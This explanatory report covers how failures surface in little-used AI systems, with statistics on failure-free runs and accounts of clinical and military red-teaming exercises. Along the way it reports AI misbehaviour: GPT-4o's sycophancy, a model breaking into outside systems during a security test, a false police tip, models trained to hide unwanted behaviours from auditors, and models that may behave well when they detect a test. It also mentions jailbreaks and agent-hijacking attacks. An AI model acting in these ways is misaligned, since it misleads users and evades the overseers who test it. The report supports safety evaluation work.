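# Finding failures in AI systems that few people use

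## How failures normally come to light, and what a niche system lacks

An AI system fails when its outputs or actions depart from what they should be, whether or not anybody notices. Before release, developers look for failures by running the system on prepared test questions and by red-teaming it, which means having people or programs deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Some failures escape these tests, and Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards institute NIST. Testers work mostly in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use, and the same model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Many failures therefore come to light only once people are using the system, and how soon depends heavily on how many people use it.

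A niche deployment is an AI system in real use that has few users or few uses, and that outsiders probe little or not at all. Examples are a model that advises a few dozen analysts on a military network and a model that reads scans in a single hospital. Exposure, meaning the number of times or hours people have used a system, builds up slowly in these deployments. They also lack the large number of people using or probing a system that most of the usual ways of discovering failures rely on.

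### What a crowd of users finds

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company missed the problem before launch. Scores on its offline test sets looked good. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers remarked that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none named sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test that measured it. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, and on Monday the company began to withdraw the update. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints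 about tone* (2025) covered the reversal.

A single flattering reply can pass for politeness. The fault was a pattern across many conversations, and ChatGPT produced enough of those in one weekend for people to see it. The kind of feedback also mattered, since the A/B test had real users too but, according to OpenAI, lacked the right signals. It gathered thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a sycophantic model can do well on all of them. After the full release, users could describe the problem in their own words.

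The developer of a popular system learns of failures through ratings, usage logs and other channels, including bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report flaws. Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared seven AI companies and found, for instance, that Anthropic paid up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak (a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many questions at once), while DeepSeek had no such programme. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March. It already had one for security flaws, under which it had rewarded 417 findings, according to digit.fyi.

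Bounties suit some failures much better than others. OpenAI's safety programme accepts an attack that hijacks a user's AI agent only if it works at least 50% of the time. A rare input that triggers the failure reliably could still earn a reward, but a failure that occurs at random, once in thousands of runs on the same input, could not. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 forum post, reported that Google will not pay for hallucinations and counted only six rewards from OpenAI's safety programme. Open bounties can also attract many invalid reports. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*, reported that Google had stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid.

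Independent researchers probe public systems without waiting for a bounty, since all they need is an account. It is less clear where they should report what they find. In 2025 Longpre and colleagues called for better ways to handle outside reports of flaws. Rao and colleagues quote them as saying that there is no central body to receive reports and no infrastructure for coordinating a response to serious flaws. Reporting arrangements are therefore incomplete even for the most popular systems, and they work as well as they do because so many people look for flaws and report them.

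### Where niche systems are found

The US military runs commercial frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models on the market, on its classified systems. The users hold security clearances, and anyone who wants to test the models in place needs one too, so a failure becomes known first, and perhaps only, to people inside the network. Rao and colleagues note that a developer does not learn how customers use its model unless whoever deploys it monitors that use and passes the information on. Participants in NIST's workshops listed the monitoring of air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks, as an open question. Journalists and academics have even less access. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on records that The Intercept had to sue to obtain. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic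 by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported an official's estimate that about 90% of the classified systems running frontier models had moved from Anthropic's models to other suppliers' by September. Such a change makes failures harder to spot in one respect, because the new model may have different quirks from those users had learned to watch for.

A system isn't niche just because the military uses it. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal, had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

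In medicine, the users are clinicians. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 1,016 AI-enabled devices by December 2024, 777 of them in radiology. That count omits the tools hospitals build for themselves. Some of these devices sell widely, but each installation is still partly a niche of its own, because a different scanner or scanning protocol can degrade a model that worked well elsewhere. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs developers tested a system on and the inputs it receives in use.

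The manufacturer and the hospital can test a medical system, but outsiders mostly cannot, and logs may contain personal data that the hospital has no legal right to share. Much therefore depends on the hospital's own checks. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* found that hospitals did little to evaluate models on local data. In a national sample cited in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024. Manufacturers do not make up for this. A review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The clinician who used a system may learn of its error if the right diagnosis ever emerges, and the manufacturer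 and the regulator learn of it if the clinician tells someone.

Industrial plants use AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published by CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate in December 2025, warns of models that drift as a process changes and of AI that bypasses safety procedures. It leaves the plant's owner and operator to manage both. A summary from New Zealand's cyber security agency, the NCSC, encourages operators to test their models continuously and include AI in their incident response plans, but there is no penalty if they don't. Few owners of a waterworks would let outsiders experiment on it for a reward. The people who run the plant use the system, and they and their suppliers test it and see it fail.

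Developers also withhold some general-purpose models from the public. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to roughly 50 partner organisations in April 2026, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced about 150 more in June, each of which had to meet security requirements first. Meanwhile, Anthropic's own staff were using the model heavily for coding and generating data. A model like this may be used a great many times and still lack outside scrutiny. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal use generates none of the user reports, academic analysis, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors that a public release does, although internal versions often run with fewer safeguards and wider access to company systems.

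When a model is used internally, its developer decides who else may test it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic invited David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to attack part of its internal monitoring and security systems. He spent three weeks on this and found several new vulnerabilities. California requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these give much less detail than a description of each failure would. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) says companies will probably identify safety problems in internally used systems mostly after running into them, though it acknowledges that outsiders have little evidence to judge by.

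### The discovery chain

The same product describes how failures become known in any of these settings, popular or niche:

known failures = uses × failure rate × chance of being noticed × chance of being reported

"Known" here means known to someone who can act on it, such as the developer, the operator or an authority. The failure rate is the share of uses that end in failure.

Take an advisory model that 40 staff consult 10,000 times a year between them, which is about once per person per working day. Suppose that one use in 20,000 ends in a severe failure, such as a confident recommendation that would do serious harm if someone followed it. Suppose also that users notice half of these failures and report a tenth of the ones they notice. Then

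10,000 × 1/20,000 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 0.025 reports a year,

or one report in about 40 years. Over those 40 years the model would fail severely about 20 times. A public service with the same failure rate and 10 million uses a day would have 500 severe failures daily, and its developer would receive 25 reports a day.

No organisation keeps a model for 40 years, so a shorter span is more telling. Over five years of service, if failures strike independently, the chance of at least one severe failure is about 92%. The chance that anyone reports one is about 12%. The likeliest history of this system is therefore a clean record with two or three severe failures behind it. (Silence from users who catch every failure would be worth more, since it puts a ceiling on the failure rate, though a high one.)

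The reporting fraction of a tenth is borrowed by analogy from medicine, where doctors have had formal schemes for reporting the side effects of drugs for decades. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a British estimate that 10% or less of side effects were formally reported, and *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* repeats a 2006 estimate of 5 to 10%. People sometimes report severe cases more reliably, but the rates vary widely. The hospital review describes an Australian centre that had reports for 71.6% of its severe skin reactions, and a Canadian study of 674 episodes of a life-threatening skin condition in which 4% were reported. If the tenth in the chain is replaced with the Australian rate, the result is one report in just under six years. With the Canadian rate, it is one in a hundred years.

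The half is an assumption, and it is hard to check because a failure that nobody noticed leaves no record to count. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) found that neither monitoring nor evaluation had flagged 53% of 36 public AI incidents, but the sample is small and includes only incidents that eventually came to light. Individual cases do show how easily a failure can go unnoticed. In July 2026, Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model make up and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and nobody forwarded it, so the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

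Even complete logs don't guarantee that a failure will be found. Anthropic found in August 2026 that one of its models had broken into outside systems during a security test in January. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the episode, and the company later searched roughly 481 million. Both failures happened in a developer's own runs rather than in a deployment, and a hospital or a plant would have far fewer people and tools for such a search.

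A developer who receives twenty-five reports a day can also compare cases and work out what they share. When only one report arrives in decades, the person who receives it may reasonably treat it as a fluke.

### What a small system has in its favour

Some features of niche systems make their failures easier to find. Many do a single job, so their operational profile (how often each kind of input and situation occurs in real use) is narrower, and testers can hope to cover most of it. But performance can still vary widely within a single job. The hospital review that supplied the 58.1% figure mentions a voice-based monitoring system that achieved 94% completion on questions about daily activities but less than 10% on questions about treatments.

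The users are usually trained staff whom the operator knows by name. An operator can meet with all 40 of them once a month and ask what went wrong, which should raise the chance that a failure is reported well above one in ten. The GPT-4o episode is mildly encouraging because a few attentive experts sensed a problem that did not show up in the test scores or the A/B test, though they could not say what it was. OpenAI overruled them but has since promised to give such judgements more weight.

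The greatest advantage of a niche system is that one person can read every output. Ten thousand uses a year come to 40 per working day, which a reviewer spending five minutes on each could finish in under three and a half hours. Nobody could do that for 10 million. Checking every output would bring both uncertain fractions in the chain close to one, but only if the reviewer has the ground truth, meaning the correct answer to judge each output against. In many niche settings that answer arrives late or never. Checking every output also wouldn't change the first two terms, so even a perfect reviewer who started today would read, on average, two years of output before finding the first severe failure.

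## What a run of uses without failure proves

Suppose the advisory model with 10,000 uses a year has no severe failures in its first year, and a reviewer who had the right answers confirmed this by checking every output. The model's true rate of severe failure could still be higher than the clean record suggests, and a short calculation shows how much higher.

### The rule of three

If every use fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n uses in a row all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability shrinks as p grows. The usual upper limit on p is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

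(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

If n uses produce no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, n uses would include at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. In *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) also give the exact solution, which is always slightly lower than the approximation. Doctors have used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero.

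For the advisory model, 3/n is 3 in 10,000, or one severe failure in about 3,300 uses. A model with that rate would average three severe failures a year, so a year without failure can't rule it out. The same holds at any volume, because a run without failure only rules out averages above three failures per run of that length. Three a year is an upper bound rather than a best guess, and the model's true rate in the example is one in 20,000 uses, or an average of half a failure a year.

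The same arithmetic applies to tests before release. AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful requests for testing language models, and a model that handles all of them safely could still fail on up to 0.57% of such prompts. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that this result is useful evidence about common failures, since 299 clean prompts are enough to rule out a rate of 1%. It is very weak evidence about rare failures. If someone is unsure whether a model fails once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, a clean score on all 520 lowers the odds of the worse rate by only 23%.

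### How long a failure takes to appear

If a failure has rate p, the probability that it occurs at least once in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a rate of one in 20,000 and a year of 10,000 uses, this is 39%. The model therefore has a 61% chance of completing its first year without a failure, even though it has a severe flaw and the reviewer missed nothing.

Chance that a failure occurs at least once within a year:

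| Failure rate | 1,000 uses a year | 10,000 uses a year | 100,000 uses a year | 1 million uses a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

The average wait for a first failure is 1/p uses, or the two years mentioned earlier for the advisory model. A 95% chance of seeing a failure takes 3/p uses, which for that model is 60,000 uses, or six years. The operator would also need six years without a failure to claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no worse than one in 20,000. A service with 10 million uses a day reaches 60,000 uses in under nine minutes.

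### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 apply this reasoning to software that lives depend on. The standard example was the civil airliner, for which regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, imagine an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failure is then

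t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The formula gives even odds that a system will run without failure for as long again as it already has. An observer who wants even odds of a billion clean hours must therefore already have seen a billion, or about 114,000 years. One clean year of the advisory model gives even odds of a second clean year, but only a one in six chance that the next five are all clean.

An observer with good prior reasons to trust the program can conclude more from a run without failure, but Littlewood and Strigini found the usual reasons too weak. Even if all eight of a developer's earlier products met the target, the chance that the ninth does too is only 90%. Debugging is also too weak a reason, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that rarely cause failures remain. In one command and control system, the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold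 between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long such testing would take. If a system may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, testing one copy until the first expected failure would take over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. The paper also considers having several separately written programs vote on each answer. If three programs each failed independently once in a million inputs, two of them would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programs written by different teams tend to fail on the same inputs. In an experiment with 27 versions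 of a program and a million test inputs, shared errors were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Proving that shared errors are rare enough takes as much testing as measuring the whole system's reliability directly.

Butler and Finelli's calculations include an exception that favours niche systems. If a system receives inputs only occasionally, a test can run through years' worth of them quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, the million years of testing fall to 32 years for a system with one input an hour and to 16 days for one with an input a month. They thought this too optimistic, partly because slow systems usually take longer over each input and partly because somebody has to check each answer. Both problems apply to the advisory model. It could answer 60,000 realistic test questions, or six years' worth, in a week at ten seconds each,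 but checking the answers at five minutes each would take one person about two and a half years.

The argument also concerns very low failure rates, and many niche systems have more modest targets. Before the Sizewell B nuclear power station opened in Britain, testers put its computer-based protection system through 5,000 simulated emergencies. Bishop and Povyakalo report that these tests supported a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 emergencies, with 99% confidence.

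About twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, stood by their basic message but updated some of it. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubts were now whether the test equipment worked properly and whether it judged the answers correctly. They said that what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence someone has the resources to collect, and complained that other authors credited them with a fixed limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They also rejected the conclusion some had drawn from their work that regulators might as well certify software without numbers. If they were rewriting the original paper, they would put more weight on how confident anyone can be that a claimed failure rate is true.

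Claims about short periods need less evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that a new type of aircraft doesn't have to be proven for its whole service life when it is certified. The evidence from development and flight tests only has to cover the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. Those six months then become evidence for the next six. After the advisory model has run for a year without failure, the formula above gives a 92% chance of another month without failure.

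### When the uses change

All these figures depend on assumptions, and IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, lists the main ones. One is that the test cases occur in the same proportions as in real use. The upper bound is too low if future uses are harder than past ones, and too high if the operator has been trying out unusually hard cases.

A small system can go badly wrong when its mix of uses changes, because some kinds of use will hardly have occurred before. Suppose that 100 of the advisory model's 10,000 uses were during emergencies. The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. For these 100 uses, it gives an upper bound of 3% on the rate of severe failure. If an emergency then lasted a whole year, the clean record would be compatible with up to 300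 severe failures instead of three.

Testers can correct for a known difference between the mix of cases in testing and the mix in real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests sorting the test cases into classes, estimating how often each class occurs in real use, and weighting the results to match. This works only for classes that the tests covered. When there were no failures, reweighting leaves the estimated failure rate at zero, and most of the uncertainty comes from the classes with the fewest tests.

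A record of safe use in one setting can be partial evidence of safety in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter and is about to drive in summer. The usual practice is to count the winter record in full or not at all. The paper instead counts part of it, depending on how confident an assessor is that summer is no more dangerous. At 90% confidence, 1,000 winter scenarios without failure counted as much as about 120 in summer, and adding more winter driving helped less and less.

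### When failures come in bursts

The rule of three also assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons why this may be false. A system may receive a series of similar inputs that it handles badly, or one failure may corrupt its internal state and cause more. Inputs may be similar, for example, when ten analysts in an office ask the model about the same event on the same morning.

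*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), a companion paper by the same authors, adds a second number to the calculation, λ, which is the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. Its formula implies that the upper bound rises from 3/n to about 3/(n × (1 − λ)). If λ is 0.9, failures come in bursts of ten on average, and the advisory model's clean year is compatible with 30 severe failures a year, in three bursts. In the extreme case where λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first. A system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests, and tests after the first would add no information. Something similar could happen if a model recognises that it's in a test and behaves well throughout, a possibility that Kaur also raises.

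The two papers show when an assessor can more safely assume independence. The assumption is reasonable for a system that acts rarely and returns to the same state each time, like a reactor's protection system. A language model comes fairly close if it starts every conversation afresh, but not if it remembers earlier ones. Assuming independence also does little harm when failures are spread more evenly than chance would predict, because the bound barely changes.

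For cases in between, Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the most pessimistic starting beliefs that the evidence allows. They gave an assessor a 5% suspicion that results were positively linked. At first, this barely affected the assessor's confidence in the system. But as clean tests piled up, confidence peaked and then fell towards zero, because a very long clean run began to suggest that the tests were too easy or that the checker was missing failures. This decline doesn't occur if the software is simple enough that it may contain no faults, but Salako and Zhao rule that out for the machine learning in self-driving cars. A few isolated failures can also prevent the decline, since they show that the results aren't all linked and that the checker can recognise a failure.

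### When nobody recognises the failure

A missed failure is counted as a success, so the upper bound is too low. If reviewers catch a fraction d of failures, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). When users notice half of the advisory model's severe failures, a year in which they notice none is compatible with an average of six. If they also report only a tenth of those they notice, as in the earlier example, a developer who hears nothing all year can rule out only averages above 60 severe failures a year. If users never recognise a kind of failure, the lack of reports puts no limit on how often it happens. False alarms make the bound too high, but a second look can usually correct them.

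At Sizewell B, the checking was easy because the right response to every simulated emergency was to shut the reactor down. Checking is much harder when the system's output changes what happens next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a safety monitor that makes a car brake. The car stops safely, but that doesn't show that it needed to brake, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't. The same problem arises when a doctor follows an AI system's advice to treat a patient. Salako and Muhammad also found that records which note a failure but not its type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

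### When the system changes

A clean record applies only to the version of the system that produced it. If a supplier replaces the model without telling the operator, the count mixes two systems, and the bound is too low if the new one is worse and too high if it's better. It is safest to restart the count after every update. An operator who does this and updates the advisory model k times a year, at even intervals, can never show that the rate is below 3 × k severe failures a year. With monthly updates, that is 36. The classified systems that switched from Anthropic's models to other suppliers' in 2026 also lost their counts.

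This also applies to updates that fix a known failure, because a fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini thought the only way to gain confidence in a fix was to run the software for a long time afterwards. Bishop and Povyakalo say that testers of nuclear protection systems would correct the fault and repeat all the tests.

Restarting the count after a fix can be too lenient because it discards the failure along with the successes. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a more cautious method, published by Littlewood and Wright in 1997, that keeps the whole record and assumes the fix made no difference. In one example, a program must handle 4,602 demands without failure to support 99% confidence that it will handle the next 46. After one failure, the required total rises to 9,229.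 If that failure came at demand 1,000, restarting the count would require only 5,602 in all.

Giving an updated model partial credit for its predecessor's record would help niche operators a great deal, but Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Until someone can justify such credit, an operator has to choose between leaving a model alone so its record can grow and updating it to remove known flaws.

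## Red-teaming by specialists and cleared staff

In ordinary use, the advisory model takes two years on average to produce its first severe failure. A red team can find a failure sooner by choosing inputs that seem likely to cause one. In computer security, where the practice comes from, the team plays an attacker. Most users of a niche system want it to work, so its red team also needs people who use it in good faith and can recognize wrong answers.

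### How an exercise runs

The organisers first choose which harms to look for. Red teams generally try to cover everything that could go wrong and work from published lists of risks, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025). Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare*, describe a workshop that started from the users' work instead. In each group, a clinician described their usual workflow, and the group looked for points where a language model might help and wrote prompts for them. The organisers assumed that users meant well and looked for realistic clinical questions that a model answered in a way that could harm a patient.

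The workshop had 46 participants in 12 groups, each with at least one clinical expert. One prompt described a 79-year-old woman with severe knee pain and asked about her surgical options, and GPT-4o favoured a total knee replacement. Her symptoms pointed to sciatica or an inflamed bursa in front of the kneecap, and neither is a good reason to replace a knee. The experts were needed because a layperson would probably have accepted GPT-4o's answer.

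Experts can be expensive to recruit. *SafeMed-R1* (2026) describes a medical language model whose developers spent two months recruiting 160 paid physicians in 14 specialties to review questions and answers. Almost half of the physicians were in their first or second year of residency. On a classified network, the testers also need clearances. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the US Defense Department do this work itself, because outside vendors are unlikely to match its knowledge of missions, classified threats and unusual cases. If a system has only 40 users, though, the red team may be the same people who use it every day, and they may try only the questions they always ask. Borrowing a few analysts from another office would help.

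The testers then need access to the system as its users see it. At the workshop, two of the four models had a custom portal that didn't accept images, so nobody could find image errors in them. In a plant or a military unit, realistic access also includes the connected databases and the conditions of the job. Most demonstrations of attacks on AI have taken place in laboratories where the researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model, according to *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA started a programme called SABER to send red teams against AI-enabled ground and air vehicles in realistic exercises. It describes the security risks of such systems in operation as "largely unknown". One contractor on the programme, Kitware (2026), announced in May a two-year, $4 million award that includes field tests.

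Someone also has to judge whether each reported answer is a failure, and experts don't always agree. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians graded a model's answers against a list of criteria. Their agreement averaged 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Individual physicians' kappas were only 0.48 to 0.69 on whether the model had applied the evidence properly. A team will learn more by recording such disagreements than by settling them with a quick vote.

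Next, the organisers merge duplicates. Two testers may describe the same problem in different words, and a single fault can produce dozens of findings. The workshop ended with 32 unique prompts, which the organisers sorted into ten categories such as hallucination and sycophancy. A record of who found what is useful because the overlap between two teams' findings helps to estimate what both missed.

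The last step is to fix the problems and test again. Balazadeh and colleagues could not fix the commercial models, but two to four months later they tried all the prompts on all four models. Many failures didn't recur, in some cases even on the model that had produced them. An update may have fixed these failures, or they may occur only some of the time. If a model fails on 30% of runs, a single retest has a 70% chance of missing the failure, while ten retests have a 3% chance of all missing it.

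Retests should also include questions that the old version answered well. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise with 80 participants in which newer models gave inappropriate answers to 21.5% of the questions that GPT-3.5 had answered appropriately.

A small operator can do all this. The workshop's groups had about two hours each, which comes to roughly three person-hours per failing prompt. At that pace, five analysts would find about a dozen in a day, though models have improved since 2024 and easy failures are probably rarer now.

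### The military medicine exercise

On 2 January 2025, the US Defense Department announced a much larger exercise, sponsored by its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and run by the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. According to the announcement, reprinted in full in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, more than 200 people took part and reported over 800 "findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases". The participants included clinicians and healthcare analysts from the armed services, the Defense Health Agency and the military's medical university. They compared three popular language models on two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot.

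According to a spokesperson in DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases that could impact the military's healthcare'*, the participants were volunteers who acted out realistic tasks with fictional cases. Using fictional cases protected patients' privacy but may have made the tests easier than real records would have. The organisers hid the models' names to prevent bias, and the Department didn't reveal them afterwards. The only kind of problem the Department described was demographic bias.

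The Department did not say how severe the findings were, how many were duplicates, how many a reviewer had confirmed or how many prompts the participants had tried. With about four findings per participant, the total could mean 800 different problems or a few dozen that many people found. Perez, reporting for the trade publication MeriTalk, dropped the qualifier "potential" and wrote that the pilot had identified more than 800 vulnerabilities.

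Two products were supposed to follow: test datasets for judging future vendors and tools, and a playbook that would let other parts of the Department run their own exercises. Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* focused on the datasets. Almost two years later, neither product appears to be public, though the Department may be using both internally. CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* page does offer a general toolkit for generative AI. The datasets would be especially useful to a small military clinic, which could test a new model without recruiting 200 people. They would need regular updates, however, because a fixed set of prompts goes out of date when models change as quickly as those in Balazadeh and colleagues' workshop.

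### Why a count of findings is not a failure rate

Suppose that all of the advisory model's severe failures happen when its sources contradict each other. This comes up once in 2,000 uses, and the model fails in a tenth of those cases, so its overall failure rate is one in 20,000. An analyst who suspects the problem writes 200 prompts with contradictory sources, and about 20 of them fail, a rate of 10%. Another analyst tests the same model with 200 prompts that have no such contradictions and finds no severe failures.

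The first analyst could work out the real rate by multiplying the 10% by the share of real uses in which sources conflict. That share has to come from usage logs. The analyst would also have to assume that the 200 prompts were typical of such cases and that the model never fails severely anywhere else. The exercise can't establish the second assumption because it didn't test every other kind of use.

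The calculation also needs a record of the prompts that the model handled well. Balazadeh and colleagues asked participants to report failures rather than good answers, and they acknowledge that their data can't show how common harmful answers are. Chang and colleagues kept the good answers too, and found that 20.1% of 1,504 responses to 376 prompts were inappropriate. Balazadeh and colleagues report that 143 of those 376 prompts (38%) drew an inappropriate response from at least one model. People wrote the prompts to put the models under stress, so neither percentage predicts how often a doctor would get a bad answer in ordinary use.

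The number of attempts also affects the results. If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each attempt, a team that tries it once will probably report that the system resisted, while a team that tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of reporting a success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when "attack success rates" from different exercises can count as measurements of safety. At a minimum, the teams would have to agree on what counts as a success and how many attempts to allow.

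A confirmed finding still proves that the system can fail in a particular way, however many runs finish without a failure. In the example, the first analyst's prompts fail 2,000 times as often as ordinary uses do, so an afternoon of testing finds a problem that would take years to appear in ordinary use. The operator can then warn users about contradictory sources, or block questions that involve them, without knowing the overall failure rate.

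### What automated red teams find and miss

Language models can now do much of the attacking. In Petri, a widely used tool, an auditor model invents a scenario, talks to the target model and simulates the responses of any software the target tries to use. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes Petri and several related tools, including auditing agents that Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 4 before its release. It also reports that existing auditors often refuse to play a malicious user or play one badly, which makes the target look safer than it is.

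In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an auditing agent finds deliberately hidden problems. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 unwanted behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit it. The agent investigated each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

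The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with its best tool, which had a second model write many varied prompts. Most of the improvement came from versions trained on documents describing their behaviour. The improvement largely disappeared for versions that were trained on examples and had the strongest training against confessing. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest model available, so a current one might do better.

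The choice of scenarios strongly affected which behaviours the agent found. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave it summaries of conversations from Petri, its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. But it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, while its successes with an animal welfare behaviour fell from 60 to 37. They attribute the uneven results partly to Petri's standard scenarios, many of which involve opportunities for sabotage. An advisory model that agrees too readily with its analysts could therefore pass an audit because the scenarios didn't include long, ordinary conversations.

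An auditor can work with little information about the setting if it knows which behaviour to look for. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the four steps of a real incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The auditor received only a general description of the behaviour at each step. Success rates varied greatly, and the step that the researchers had found most laborious to reproduce by hand was also hard for the auditor. More computing power would help with rare behaviours by allowing more attempts. But the descriptions came from an incident that had already happened. For a system that has never visibly failed, someone has to think of which behaviours to look for, and the simulation has to be accurate enough to be useful and convincing enough that the model doesn't recognise it as a test.

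Automated judging has similar limits. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026), an automated judge scored eleven models on medical questions, and human reviewers corrected its scores. Most of the corrections concerned dangerous situations such as suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions. The judge had scored sympathetic answers too highly when they left out a necessary safety step. It also sometimes missed cases where a model changed its recommendation because of a patient's demographic details, without a medical reason.

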